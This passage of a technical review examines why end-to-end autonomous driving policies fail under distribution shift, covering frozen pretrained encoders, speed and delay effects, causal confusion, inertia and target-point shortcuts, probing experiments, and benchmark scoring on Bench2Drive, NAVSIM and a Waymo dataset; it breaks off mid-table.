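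The same problem affects the averages in the table. They cover five environments with one change and seven with two, but the figures of more than 85% after three changes come from only three environments. Without the two sets of dry daytime city drives, the BLIP-2 policy's averages fall steadily from 96% to 92% to 90% instead of rebounding at three changes. Pretrained features still help a great deal.

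*The Constant Eye* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoided this ambiguity for changes in appearance. It used an image generator to restyle real NAVSIM scenes with effects such as heavy snow, dusk or motion blur, while leaving the road layout almost unchanged. Three planners that output paths lost 10.1%, 7.9% and 5.8% of their scores. A change in appearance alone can therefore impair a planner, though these losses are not comparable with the 31% in VISTA, because there a badly steered car also moves into unfamiliar positions.

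### Frozen pretrained encoders

The largest gains in Mallak and Maalouf's study came from changing the encoder, the first stage of the network, which turns an image into numerical features. DINO's encoder learned from images alone, and those of CLIP and BLIP-2 learned from images paired with text. None of them learned from driving commands. Mallak and Maalouf froze these encoders, keeping their parameters fixed, and trained only a small transformer to turn the features into steering and throttle. Average success under shift rose from 57.2% to 84.0% with DINO, 86.4% with CLIP and 88.5% with BLIP-2. With BLIP-2, night on a rural road lowered success by only 8 percentage points, but the dry daytime city still lowered it by 39.

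Freezing the pretrained encoder also seems to matter. Wang and colleagues trained one of their planners twice with the same DINOv3 encoder, once with the encoder frozen and once adjusting it during training (fine-tuning). The two versions scored equally on the original images, but on restyled images the frozen version lost 2.2% and the fine-tuned version lost 7.5%. With a larger frozen encoder, all three planners lost 1.0% or less. Training the original planners on some of the other restyled images helped less, leaving losses of 3.1% to 5.3%. Freezing probably helps because fine-tuning lets the encoder pick up textures that predict the right path only in the training recordings.

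*FROST-Drive* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a second test, on a Waymo dataset of rare driving events. Its network uses a frozen encoder from the vision-language model InternVL3 and outputs a path for the next five seconds. A path scores 10 points if it stays close enough to the recorded one. At 40 km/h or more, that means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds. Beyond those limits, the score falls exponentially.

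| Encoder | Training on driving data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet photographs | frozen | 7.39 |
| Vision transformer | fine-tuned | 7.79 |
| From the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3 | fine-tuned | 8.13 |
| From the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3 | frozen | 8.17 |
| From the 78-billion-parameter InternVL3 | frozen | 8.24 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that freezing preserves knowledge that fine-tuning would damage. However, the like-for-like gain from freezing is only 0.04 points, and the frozen ImageNet encoder did worst. The encoder's pretraining evidently matters more here than whether its parameters stay fixed. The frozen 14-billion-parameter version had a clearer advantage in average distance from the recorded path over five seconds, at 1.88 metres against 2.19. All of these results are open-loop.

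### More drives, more varied drives and extra frames

Mallak and Maalouf also varied the amount of training data. Their headline result is a gain of 11.8 percentage points when going from 5 recorded drives to 14, but the 5 drives were recorded in spring and the 14 in summer. With summer drives in both cases, the gain was 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. A policy trained on a single autumn drive reached 51.5%, compared with 45.4% for one trained on five spring drives.

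More varied training data helped the BLIP-2 policy where it was weakest. Adding night drives to the daytime training data raised its success in the dry daytime city from 60.6% to 70.1%. Adding daytime city drives as well raised success in a rainy city to 93.1%, compared with 80.7% with the original training data. However, success fell slightly in the original environment, from 100% to 98.9%, and somewhat more in snow, from 99.1% to 94.1%.

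Mallak and Maalouf also recommend winter training for policies that will face isolated changes, because a policy trained in snow scored 98% after one change. Little evidence supports this advice. If they used the same environments as in their other tests, the only one that differed from a snowy day with cars by a single change was a snowy day with animals.

Giving the transformer 16 frames instead of one lowered its average success under shift from 57.2% to 49.2%. A convolutional network with a memory for earlier frames reached 47.0%. The 16-frame transformer succeeded only 61% of the time even in its own training environment, and the first change barely lowered that rate. Its main problem was therefore poor driving to begin with, so these results don't show that motion is useless. Mallak and Maalouf conclude only that simply adding frames is not enough.

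### Why one frame cannot reveal speed

Two cars that pass the same point at different speeds record nearly the same image, apart from some motion blur. They may still need different steering. If 0.3 seconds pass between the image and the car's response, the policy must start a turn 4.2 metres before the bend at 50 km/h, but 6.7 metres before it at 80 km/h. A single-frame policy computes one output for each image $o$. If its training data contain several speeds $v$, the squared error is smallest when it outputs the average,

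$$\pi(o)=\sum_v P(v\mid o)\,s^*(o,v),$$

where $s^*(o,v)$ is the right steering for that image and speed. Just before a bend, the average is too weak for the fast car and too strong for the slow one. More data at different speeds cannot fix this, because the missing information isn't in the image.

Tampuu, Roosild and Uduste (2024), in *The Effects of Speed and Delays on Test-Time Performance*, tested the effect of speed using one-tenth-scale cars on a 17-metre indoor track. Their networks controlled only the steering. Because humans drive clumsily at high speed, they had a trained network drive the laps they recorded as data, both slow (0.7 metres per second) and fast (1.1 metres per second).

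| Training speed | Frames | Collisions in 10 slow laps | Collisions in 10 fast laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | one | 0 | 10 |
| Fast | one | 16 | 2 |
| Slow | three | 0 | 20 |
| Fast | three | 19 | 8 |

When driving slowly, a policy trained on fast laps turned too early and hit the inside wall, while policies trained on slow laps turned too late at high speed and hit the outside wall. An open-loop test would have missed much of this. The single-frame policy trained on fast laps had an average steering error of 0.0237 on fast recordings and 0.0266 on slow ones, but its collisions rose from 2 when driving fast to 16 when driving slowly.

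A policy can infer speed from three frames, but a new speed also makes the spacing between those frames unfamiliar. Tampuu and colleagues confirmed this by skipping frames in slow recordings. The individual images were unchanged, but the network's internal activity moved further from its usual patterns. The policy can instead take the measured speed as an input, but this risks the inertia problem, in which the policy learns to keep a stationary car stationary.

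Policies that output a path depend less on speed, because a separate controller handles the car's physics. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* scores several candidate speeds along the planned path, which lets existing models follow a requested speed without training on such requests. However, a path can also be out of date by the time the controller receives it.

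### What delay does to a good policy

A car travelling at speed $v$ covers $vL$ metres during a delay of $L$ seconds. As Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, write it, the stopping distance is

$$d_{\text{stop}}=\frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}}+vL,$$

where $a_{\max}$ is the strongest possible deceleration. Suppose that the car behind the lorry is travelling at 100 km/h and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. Braking takes 48 metres, which leaves 12 of the 60 metres to the tarpaulin for all delays. The DINO policy's computing time uses up about 1 metre. In the BLIP-2 policy's 2.36 seconds, the car covers 65 metres and reaches the tarpaulin before the first command to brake.

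The 88.5% success rate with BLIP-2 evidently doesn't account for this delay. In real time, the policy would have made fewer than three decisions per test drive. *See Less, Drive Better* (Mallak, Aasi and colleagues, 2026) roughly halved the delay by computing features for a random half of the image patches, which also improved success under shift. The slowest component still took 1.11 seconds.

In their CARLA tests, Weng and Yun added delays to a policy that computes control commands from one camera image and the car's speed. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, each version of the policy completed at least 11 of 12 runs. At 200 milliseconds, no version completed more than one run. On Bench2Drive, *SWIFT* (2026) reports a driving score of 50.2 for a different system with a 500-millisecond delay and 11.3 with a one-second delay.

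Published computing times often cover only the network, so they can also understate the delay in a car. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured a median of 1.50 seconds for the complete process with the planner DriveVA on a real vehicle, although the network alone had met a limit of 1.2 seconds.

Training can compensate for a known delay. Tampuu and colleagues paired each image with the steering command recorded a little later, so that the policy's output would be right when it took effect. They then found the fastest lap each policy could drive reliably. The human driver's laps in the training data averaged 8.3 seconds.

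| Computing time | No shift | 50 ms later | 100 ms later | 150 ms later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 ms | 8.5 s | 7.4 s | failed | failed |
| 49 ms | 8.6 s | 7.8 s | 8.0 s | failed |
| 74 ms | 10.1 s | 9.1 s | 8.5 s | failed |
| 99 ms | 11.5 s | 10.5 s | 9.4 s | 8.1 s |
| 124 ms | 12.5 s | 11.3 s | 10.6 s | 9.1 s |

Without the shift, 50 milliseconds of extra delay was enough to stop the car from keeping up with the training laps. A shift of 150 milliseconds restored roughly the original pace at the two longest delays, but at shorter delays the car could not complete a clean lap at any speed. The method therefore requires a fairly predictable delay. Longer computing times also meant fewer decisions per second, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of late commands from that of infrequent ones.

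### Changes that nobody listed

Experiments with controlled factors can link a drop in performance to a particular change if nothing else changes with it. Developers can then collect more night drives, for example, if night is the problem. But someone has to choose the factors beforehand. Mallak and Maalouf's list included animals but not tarpaulins, so we can infer little from a high score after three changes about what the policy would do behind the lorry. Pretraining doesn't guarantee a sensible response to such things either. SimLingo builds on a pretrained vision-language model, but Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) found in *Fail2Drive* that its success rate fell from 79.3% on familiar routes to 55.0% on unfamiliar ones.

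Still, frozen encoders greatly improved Mallak and Maalouf's policies, which computed no structured intermediate state such as an object list, map or go signal. If a policy with such a state beats a network trained from scratch, a pretrained encoder alone might have achieved at least as large a gain. A fair test would give two policies the same pretrained encoder and add the structured state to only one.

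Mallak and colleagues made a comparison somewhat close to this. One of their baselines divided the image into regions with a segmentation network and gave each region a single set of pretrained features. Under shift, it drove without failure for 47% of the test time on average, compared with 84% for a policy with pretrained features for each patch and 55% for one with no pretraining. They suspect that the segmentation network missed parts of the image, so the policy never received them. The baseline also used a different encoder, and its regions had no labels such as "car" or "free road", so the result is stronger evidence against that way of dividing up an image than against structured states in general.

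## Experiments that reveal what a policy relies on

If a policy drives worse at night, we know that darkness affects it, but not which part of the scene it uses in daylight. To find out, researchers remove or falsify one input at a time, change the training data, or measure the network's internal activity. They have repeatedly found policies that depend on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in the recordings but isn't the reason for it.

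### Causal confusion

The standard example, from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), is a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One network learns from images that include the dashboard, and another learns from the same images with the dashboard masked. Both closely match the driver's braking in the recordings, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on. Because the light stays off until the car brakes, this network has no cue to start braking when a pedestrian steps out.

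Let $B$ stand for braking and $L$ for the light being on. In the recordings, $P(B\mid L)$ is close to 1. But if someone switched the light on by hand, the expert would brake no more often than usual:

$$P(B\mid do(L))=P(B),$$

where $do(L)$ means setting the light instead of merely observing it. A policy needs the second kind of probability to cope with a distribution shift, and behaviour cloning learns the first.

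The dashboard example is only an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the input. In Pong, they showed the previous action as a small number in the corner of the screen. The policy given this number matched held-out expert data more closely but scored lower when it played. De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment in the video game GTA V, where a policy that received the car's past positions fitted the validation data better than one that did not. When driving in the game, it had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, although both figures varied widely.

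To find the real causes, de Haan and colleagues trained one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it could act as a separate policy for each subset. They either let these policies act and compared the rewards, or asked the expert about situations in which the policies disagreed. The second method needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger. However, $n$ inputs have $2^n$ subsets, and the approach assumes that the inputs are already separate factors such as "light on", which camera pixels are not.

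Researchers disagree about whether "causal confusion" is the right diagnosis. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that one earlier paper rejected it and attributed the failures to a distribution shift caused by the policy's own feedback. It also points out that nearly every known case has needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown that any of these fixes works on another case. The practical advice for developers is much the same under both diagnoses. Low error on recordings cannot rule out a shortcut, so they have to change the cue and watch what the policy does.

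### The inertia problem

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana, López and Gaidon, 2019) reports an early example from CARLA. In its NoCrash tests, a policy drove across a town with no traffic, regular traffic or dense traffic, and a drive failed if the car hit something. The policy received the car's speed as well as a camera image, and this led to the inertia problem, in which the policy kept a stopped car stopped.

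Driving recordings can teach a policy to stay stopped whenever its speed is zero. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 20 seconds. At ten frames a second, this gives 200 frames with a speed of zero, and the driver pulls away only in the last one. A policy that never pulls away is right in 99.5% of these frames. To do better, it must find the traffic light in the image, but this reduces its average error very little. Some researchers therefore also train policies to output an explicit stop/go signal.

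Codevilla and colleagues also found that training was unstable. The same network, trained on the same data, drove noticeably better or worse depending on the random seed. Their network and tests are now mainly of historical interest, since Bench2Drive and Longest6 v2 contain much harder situations, but training is still unstable. In several of the experiments below, the standard deviation between training runs is four to nine points of driving score, so small differences in score mean little.

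### Planning from the car's own motion

A planner can also look good in an open-loop test by relying on the car's speed. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024), Li, Yu and colleagues trained Ego-MLP, a small network with no camera input. Its inputs were the car's velocity, acceleration and yaw angle, and a driving command such as "turn left". On nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving, they compared its planned paths with those of UniAD and VAD, which also detect road users and map the road.

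| Planner | Average distance from recorded path | Collisions with others | Collisions with kerbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD, speed input set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

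Ego-MLP, the network without cameras, does about as well as the full systems on the two measures researchers had commonly used, distance and collisions with others. Li and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of nuScenes and can usually carry on as before. They added the kerb measure, which does separate Ego-MLP from the full systems. But this measure can also mislead, since a car that hardly moves rarely hits a kerb.

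With blank images, VAD's distance from the recorded path changed little, but its collisions with others rose by almost two thirds and its collisions with kerbs by half. Li and colleagues describe its planning as largely unaffected, which is true of the distance but not of the collisions. The rise in collisions shows that VAD did use its cameras, mostly in the few situations where they mattered. A planner given a speed of zero should plan a shorter path however well it uses its cameras, so a large error in the zero-speed row isn't proof of a shortcut.

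The same tests can hide the benefit of a structured intermediate state. When Li and colleagues also trained a simple camera-based planner to map the road, its overall collision rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%, but its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. The overall rate didn't reflect this improvement because turns are rare in the test data. Li and colleagues also found that UniAD's optional last step, which moves the planned path away from other road users, cut collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised kerb collisions from 1.72% to 7.83%.

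*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues that network design allows the shortcut, because most designs mix the car's motion into the scene features so early that the planner can bypass the scene. The paper's system, AdaptiveAD, has one branch that represents the scene without the car's motion, another that includes it, and a module that combines their plans. On nuScenes, AdaptiveAD's collision rate was 0.12%, against 0.28% for VAD, under this study's version of the measure.

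The case is weaker in closed loop. With the correct speed as input, AdaptiveAD had a driving score of 49.5 on Bench2Drive and VAD had 44.4. With the speed input set to zero, the scores fell to 19.9 and 14.6. Both systems lost about 30 points, so this test shows that AdaptiveAD drives better than VAD but gives little evidence that it depends less on the speed input. On NAVSIM, AdaptiveAD's design did lose somewhat less, 25 points against 30. Both systems are also well behind newer ones. AdaptiveAD completed 19% of Bench2Drive routes successfully, compared with 67% for SimLingo.

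### Steering towards the next target point

Policies in CARLA are often given their route as target points, which are map positions in the middle of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023), Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger asked why policies that learned from fixed recordings followed routes so well, when their steering errors should have compounded. They experimented with TransFuser, a network that combines camera and laser scanner data and outputs waypoints, the car's positions at fixed times in the future. Each result is the average of three training runs, each tested three times in towns that were not in the training data.

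| Version of TransFuser | Driving score | Route completion |
|---|---|---|
| Commands such as "turn right" | 32 | 56% |
| Commands, plus shifted and rotated images | 35 | 54% |
| Target points | 39 | 84% |
| Target points, new decoder | 43 | 93% |
| Target points, new decoder, shifted and rotated images | 49 | 90% |

The car strayed from its route 0.86 times per kilometre when it was given plain commands, but never when it was given target points. When Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane, the planned path pointed at the nearest target point. The network had learned to head for these points because the expert's path always passes through them. Steering towards each one brought the car back to the middle of the lane and corrected any steering error that had built up.

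This shortcut works as long as the next point is close. If the point lies beyond a bend, the car may cut the corner and end up in the oncoming lane. TransFuser did this at night in one of the towns withheld from training. The network also had to draw a map of the road, and its map of that bend was quite accurate. Its planned path did not follow this structured intermediate state, which would have prevented the error if it had.

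TransFuser averaged its features over the whole scene before planning, which discards where things are. Jaeger and colleagues suspected that information was being lost at this step, so they replaced it with a transformer decoder that can draw on individual parts of the scene. Collisions with static objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre, and to 0.10 once the training data also contained images from shifted and rotated cameras. Driving scores in these experiments varied by six to nine points between training runs, so the fall in collisions is better evidence than the rise in scores.

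### Waypoints that average over possible speeds

Jaeger and colleagues also found that waypoints combine two decisions, where to drive and how fast. In their data, the path was usually clear but the speed was not. A car approaching a green light may be able to continue, or the light may change. The expert always chose one of four target speeds: 0, 7, 18 or 29 km/h. TransFuser could output only one set of waypoints, so it compromised between the possible speeds and produced values across the whole range.

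To separate the decisions, they had the network output a path without times and a probability $p_k$ for each of the expert's speeds $v_k$. The controller can then follow the most likely speed, or the weighted average

$$\hat v=\sum_k p_k v_k.$$

If the network assigns a 60% probability to 29 km/h and 40% to stopping, the car drives at 29 km/h under the first rule and 17.4 km/h under the second.

| Output | Driving score | Collisions with vehicles per km | Collisions with static objects per km |
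|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | 49 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Path and most likely speed | 40 | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| Path and weighted speed | 50 | 0.83 | 0.02 |

The waypoints had been preventing collisions because they averaged the possible speeds, which slowed the car when the prediction was uncertain. Predicting speed explicitly did not meaningfully improve the driving score, and lowered it by nine points when the controller discarded the uncertainty. It did make that uncertainty visible, which engineers can use. Averaging is safe only for some decisions. It gives a cautious speed when the options are 0 and 29 km/h, but it would send the car straight over the tarpaulin when the options are to pass it on the left or the right.

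Training the encoder first on depth, maps and vehicle positions, and then training the whole network, raised the driving score from 50 to 54. Freezing the encoder after the first stage lowered the score to 44, whereas freezing had helped Wang and colleagues' planner on restyled images. The encoder here had seen only simulator data, so freezing may help only when the pretraining is broad. Three times as much data added another six points. The final system, TransFuser++ (the TF++ of the Fail2Drive test), scored 70 in the unfamiliar towns, compared with 39 for the original. The car never went above 35 km/h or met a static obstacle in its lane in these tests, so they don't show how it would deal with fallen planks.

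### Experts that see more than the learner

The expert in CARLA is usually a program with access to the simulator's own data, as in RoG-DAgger. If the expert brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the recording shows a car braking for no visible reason. The policy can only learn to brake there from something else that happens to be in the image. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of mismatch learner-expert asymmetry and rewrites an expert to reduce it.

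Like the expert in RoG-DAgger, LEAD's new expert ignores road users outside the learner's camera view. According to *Supplementary Material for LEAD*, it stops for a pedestrian once enough pixels of the pedestrian are visible, instead of calculating whether their paths will cross. When it turns across oncoming traffic, it treats the other vehicles as twice their real length, width and height, because the learner cannot measure their speed precisely. It also drives slightly slower in rain, fog and darkness.

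Nguyen and colleagues used TransFuser++ as the learner and changed how it received its target points. The original network received them near the end, in a small component that adjusted the path but not the speed. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Version | Longest6 v2, driving score | Bench2Drive, driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
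| New expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point enters alongside the scene features | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Previous, current and next target point | 42.1 | 89.3 |

The new expert raised the policy's score on Longest6 v2 by more than 11 points, even though the amount of data and the network stayed the same and the new expert drove no better than the old one. The score barely improved on Bench2Drive's short routes. Nguyen and colleagues simultaneously changed what the expert sees and how cautiously it drives, so we don't know which change mattered more.

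The later rows show that the target-point shortcut remained after the earlier fixes. When a target point lay in the next lane, TransFuser++ steered sharply towards it, even if something was in the way. When the point was far away or behind the car, as can happen on a roundabout, the planned path sometimes became unusable. The changes reduced this dependence, but the car strayed from its route more often because it no longer steered back to the nearest point.

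With more data and better sensors, the final system reached a driving score of 95 on Bench2Drive and 62 on Longest6 v2, but it still did badly in a town withheld from training. On long routes there, its distance-adjusted score was 4.0, compared with 14.7 for a version that had trained in that town and 58.5 for the original expert.

### Navigation commands without effect

A policy can also depend too little on its navigation input. Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, took recorded approaches to junctions from NAVSIM and gave the planner every command the junction allowed, not just the one the human driver had followed. A planned path counted as compliant if its last point, four seconds ahead, lay on the commanded route.

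Hydra-MDP, a planner that scores thousands of candidate paths and picks the best, followed only 69.6% of commands. TransFuser followed 67.5%. Wu and colleagues report that Hydra-MDP ignored more than 30% of alternative commands, but this probably understates the problem. The percentage covers 3,531 commands at 1,512 junctions, including the original command at each junction. If Hydra-MDP followed nearly all of the original commands, it failed on about half of the alternatives. However, the junctions were at most two seconds away, and some alternatives may have been hard to follow from the car's lane or at its speed.

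The recordings again explain the behaviour. Each scene comes with one command, and a car that is slowing down in a left-turn lane nearly always turns left, so the planner can infer the turn from the scene and ignore the command. The usual score for safety, progress and comfort doesn't reveal this. Hydra-MDP still scored 91.4 out of 100 on these tests, because a safe path in the wrong direction loses few points.

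Training on junctions with several commands raised compliance to 74.8% for Hydra-MDP and 81.5% for TransFuser. Compliance reached 87.6% for a modified Hydra-MDP that also had to predict whether each candidate path would comply. However, TransFuser's score for safety, progress and comfort fell from 83.4 to 72.6, and the scores for both versions of Hydra-MDP fell by about three points. Wu and colleagues attribute these drops to the difficulty of turns. These tests are not closed-loop either, so they cannot show whether a planner would have corrected its choice later.

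### Reading a policy's predictions

The experiments so far changed a policy's input and observed its output. Such changes are easier to make when the input is a list of objects. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) built a planner with this kind of input so that they could add, move and remove single objects and observe the plan. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for predictions inside the network itself.

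The study examined a behaviour-cloned policy, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and SMART, a model that imitates the movements of several vehicles at once. All three receive vehicle positions and a map instead of camera images. The data came from a Waymo collection of recorded traffic, excluding scenes with traffic lights or overpasses.

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a finished network. Jeon and colleagues divided the surroundings of the car into 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide. From the activity $h$ that belongs to one vehicle, the probe calculates

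$$\hat p=\operatorname{softmax}(Wh+b),$$

the probability that the vehicle will be in each square one, two, three or four seconds later. Only $W$ and $b$ change during the probe's training, while the policy stays as it is. If the probe does better than an identical one trained on the policy's raw input, the network has made the future position easier to read off.

The probes did better, but not by much. The cloned policy's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that here gives rare squares the same weight as common ones) stayed below 10% for other vehicles but was above 50% for the car's own future position. More training data helped up to about 10,000 scenes, after which the predictions of other vehicles stopped improving. By then the network had learned to disregard distant vehicles, but it did not single out nearby vehicles that were getting closer.

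Jeon and colleagues also removed all other vehicles from 10,000 test scenes. Both the cloned policy and the one trained by reinforcement learning then drove off the road more often, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on. The recordings contain few empty roads, and the policies had apparently learned to use other cars as a guide to where the road goes. The effect shrank as the training data grew.

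To study near-collisions, the researchers compared the probe's output shortly before a crash with its average over all test drives. If a policy anticipates danger, the probabilities around the other vehicle should rise several seconds before the crash. For the cloned policy, the signal was weak and spread out until the last second. At 50 km/h a car covers 14 metres in a second and needs 12 metres to stop at the braking strength assumed earlier, so one second of warning would leave the policy about 0.13 seconds to react to a stationary obstacle. The policy trained by reinforcement learning showed a similar pattern, but it crashed too rarely to provide much data.

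The comparison doesn't yet show that late predictions cause crashes, because it includes only encounters that ended in a crash. If predictions came just as late in dangerous encounters where the policy avoided a crash, lateness could not explain why it crashed in the others.

### Correcting a prediction inside the network

The intervention experiment comes closer to testing cause and effect. Let $g_o$ be the early activity that belongs to another vehicle, and let $w^s_l$ be the probe's weights for square $l$ at time $s$. Jeon and colleagues changed the activity to

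$$g'_o=g_o+\frac{\alpha}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S} w^s_l,$$

where $S$ is the set of prediction times and $\alpha$ sets the strength. This pushes the network towards "predicting" that the vehicle will be in square $l$. The rest of the network then runs as usual, and a second probe reads the car's own planned position from a later layer (for the policies that have one).

In some scenes, another vehicle's predicted position was moved into the self-driving car's path to test whether the plan would change to avoid it. In others, a wrong prediction was replaced with the correct one to test whether a poor plan would improve.

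| Policy | Plan adapted to a changed prediction | Plan improved after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 |

Corrections helped in 20 of 34 cases overall. The cloned policy found another route in 20 of the 23 cases where it needed one, but sped up in only 4 of the 15 where the road became clear. In some of the paper's examples, a random prediction left the plan unchanged or made it zigzag, so the improvement there didn't come just from disturbing the network. Sometimes the plan was already fine despite a wrong prediction.

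A probe shows only that information is present in a form that a simple classifier can read. The policy may never use it, just as TransFuser planned its path without regard to its accurate map. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, since the network may store it in a more complicated form, or in finer detail than 12.5-metre squares can capture. The intervention is stronger evidence that the policy uses the information, because changing the prediction changed the plan. But the added vector may also alter other things, or push the network into a state that never occurs in normal driving. More importantly, the "plan" is itself the output of a probe, and Jeon and colleagues did not let the corrected policy drive on to see whether it avoided the crash.

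The policies already received a structured description of the scene, with each vehicle's position and speed. They still depended on other cars being present on an easy road, and they registered dangerous cars late. Replacing pixels with objects therefore does not remove shortcuts, though it makes them much easier to find.

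## Benchmark results on rare and dangerous situations

A shortcut matters only if it makes a policy drive badly, and finding one doesn't show how often that happens. Researchers use benchmarks to score many policies on the same difficult scenes. Recent papers mostly use Bench2Drive, NAVSIM and a Waymo dataset of rare events. The main scores are averages, however, so two policies with the same score can differ greatly in how often they fail badly.

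### Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive averages five routes for each of its 44 scenario types, such as a parked car pulling out. The drives are short, and *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the clips in the official training set at about 150 metres long. Small errors have little time to build up over that distance.

LEAD reached a driving score of 95 in 2025, and newer systems may have passed it. In 2026, RoG-DAgger scored 90.1, and *DriveSuprim* reported 83.0 for a planner that chooses among 8,192 candidate paths. A policy can keep more than half of its points for a route after hitting a car, so it can fail many routes and still have a high average score. RoG-DAgger failed on 27% of the routes and DriveSuprim on 40%.

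Bench2Drive also has a comfort score, but *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) found that it mostly measures how long the car stands still. Across eight models, the score's correlation with stationary time was 0.97. A policy that never pulls away because of the inertia problem would therefore get a high comfort score. Their corrected metric reduced the correlation to 0.06.

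A bigger limitation for judging how policies handle unexpected situations is that the 10,000 training clips cover the same 44 types of scenario as the test. A good score therefore shows only that a policy can handle the kinds of difficult manoeuvre it was trained on.

### NAVSIM and its hard split

In NAVSIM, a planner receives recorded sensor data and outputs a path for the next four seconds. A simulated controller then steers a simple model of the car along this path. *FPD-Drive* (2026) gives the score for NAVSIM v2 as

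$$\text{EPDMS}=NC\cdot DAC\cdot DDC\cdot TLC\cdot\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,LK+2\,HC+2\,EC}{16}.$$

The four multipliers measure whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, stays in the drivable area, drives in the correct direction and obeys traffic lights. The fraction combines progress ($EP$), time to a possible collision ($TTC$), lane keeping ($LK$) and two kinds of comfort ($HC$ and $EC$). Each term lies between 0 and 1, and published scores are usually the result multiplied by 100.

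Suppose a plan gets 0.8 for progress, 0 for the comfort term that compares two successive plans, and 1 for everything else. It scores 13/16, or 81 points. If the same plan also left the road, it would score 0. The NAVSIM v1 score, PDMS, works in much the same way but has only the first two multipliers and a single comfort term.

NAVSIM v2 also cancels a penalty if the human driver's path would have incurred it, as *Adaptive-WAM* (2026) explains. A planner can therefore cross a lane marking to pass a parked lorry without penalty if the human driver did too.

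The hard split of NAVSIM v2 adds a second stage. Its developers rendered in advance what the cameras would record from various positions that the car might reach after the first plan. The planner has to plan again from these positions, with traffic that, unlike in the first version, reacts to the car. *CodeWAM* (2026) gives the combined score for a scene as

$$S=E_1\sum_j w_jE_{2,j},\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{-d_j^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_\ell e^{-d_\ell^2/2\sigma^2}},\qquad \sigma^2=0.1\ \text{m}^2.$$

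Here $E_1$ is the first-stage score, $E_{2,j}$ is the score from starting position $j$, and $d_j$ is the distance between that position and the end of the first plan. Suppose the first plan scores 0.8 and ends 0.2 metres from one starting position and 0.6 metres from another. These positions get weights of 0.83 and 0.17, respectively. If the planner scores 0.9 from the nearer position but crashes and scores 0 from the other, the second-stage score is 0.75 and the score for the whole scene is 0.60.

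On ordinary scenes, planners now match the human driver's score. In October 2026, *OSWAM* (2026) reported 90.3 points, the same as the human driver, and *VITAL* (2026) reported 90.7 under a corrected version of the calculation. But on the hard split, VITAL's planner scored 82.3 in the first stage and 47.1 in the second. Further training raised the first-stage score to 83.3 but lowered the second-stage score to 46.2. The planner evidently performs much worse when it starts from a position that no human driver put the car in, though part of the drop may come from the appearance of the second-stage images, which are synthetic.

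### The Waymo dataset and its raters

FROST-Drive's results come from the Waymo end-to-end dataset, which contains 4,021 recorded segments, according to *GGDriver* (2026). Rare and dangerous situations make up less than 0.03% of daily driving, according to Sural and Rajkumar's *DriveSafer* (2026). The test is open-loop, but it accepts more than one answer because each scored frame comes with three possible paths that human raters have marked (*AnchorReasoning*, 2026).

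For example, raters might give 9 points for slowing down and steering around planks in the road, 7 for braking to a stop and 5 for a late swerve. A plan close enough to the first path then gets 9 points, and a plan further away gets fewer. But the formula in *SimWAM* (2026) gives at least 4 points to any plan that doesn't match one of the rated paths, even if it drives straight into the planks. The final score is the average over eleven scene categories.

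Because of this minimum, rare serious failures barely lower a policy's average score. A policy that scores 8 in 95% of scenes and 4 in the rest averages 7.8, 0.2 points less than a policy that always scores 8. The gaps between leading planners are even smaller. In November 2026, *NativeDrive* (2026) reported 7.86 on the hidden test set, the highest score in its comparison among methods trained without reinforcement learning. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists 7.856 for FROST-Drive and 7.84 for SimWAM. Scores this close give almost no information about which planner fails least often.

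### The same average with five times as many failures

Suppose two planners each drive through 1,000 NAVSIM scenes.

| Planner | Scenes with a score of 0 | Average in the other scenes | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90.9 | 90.0 |
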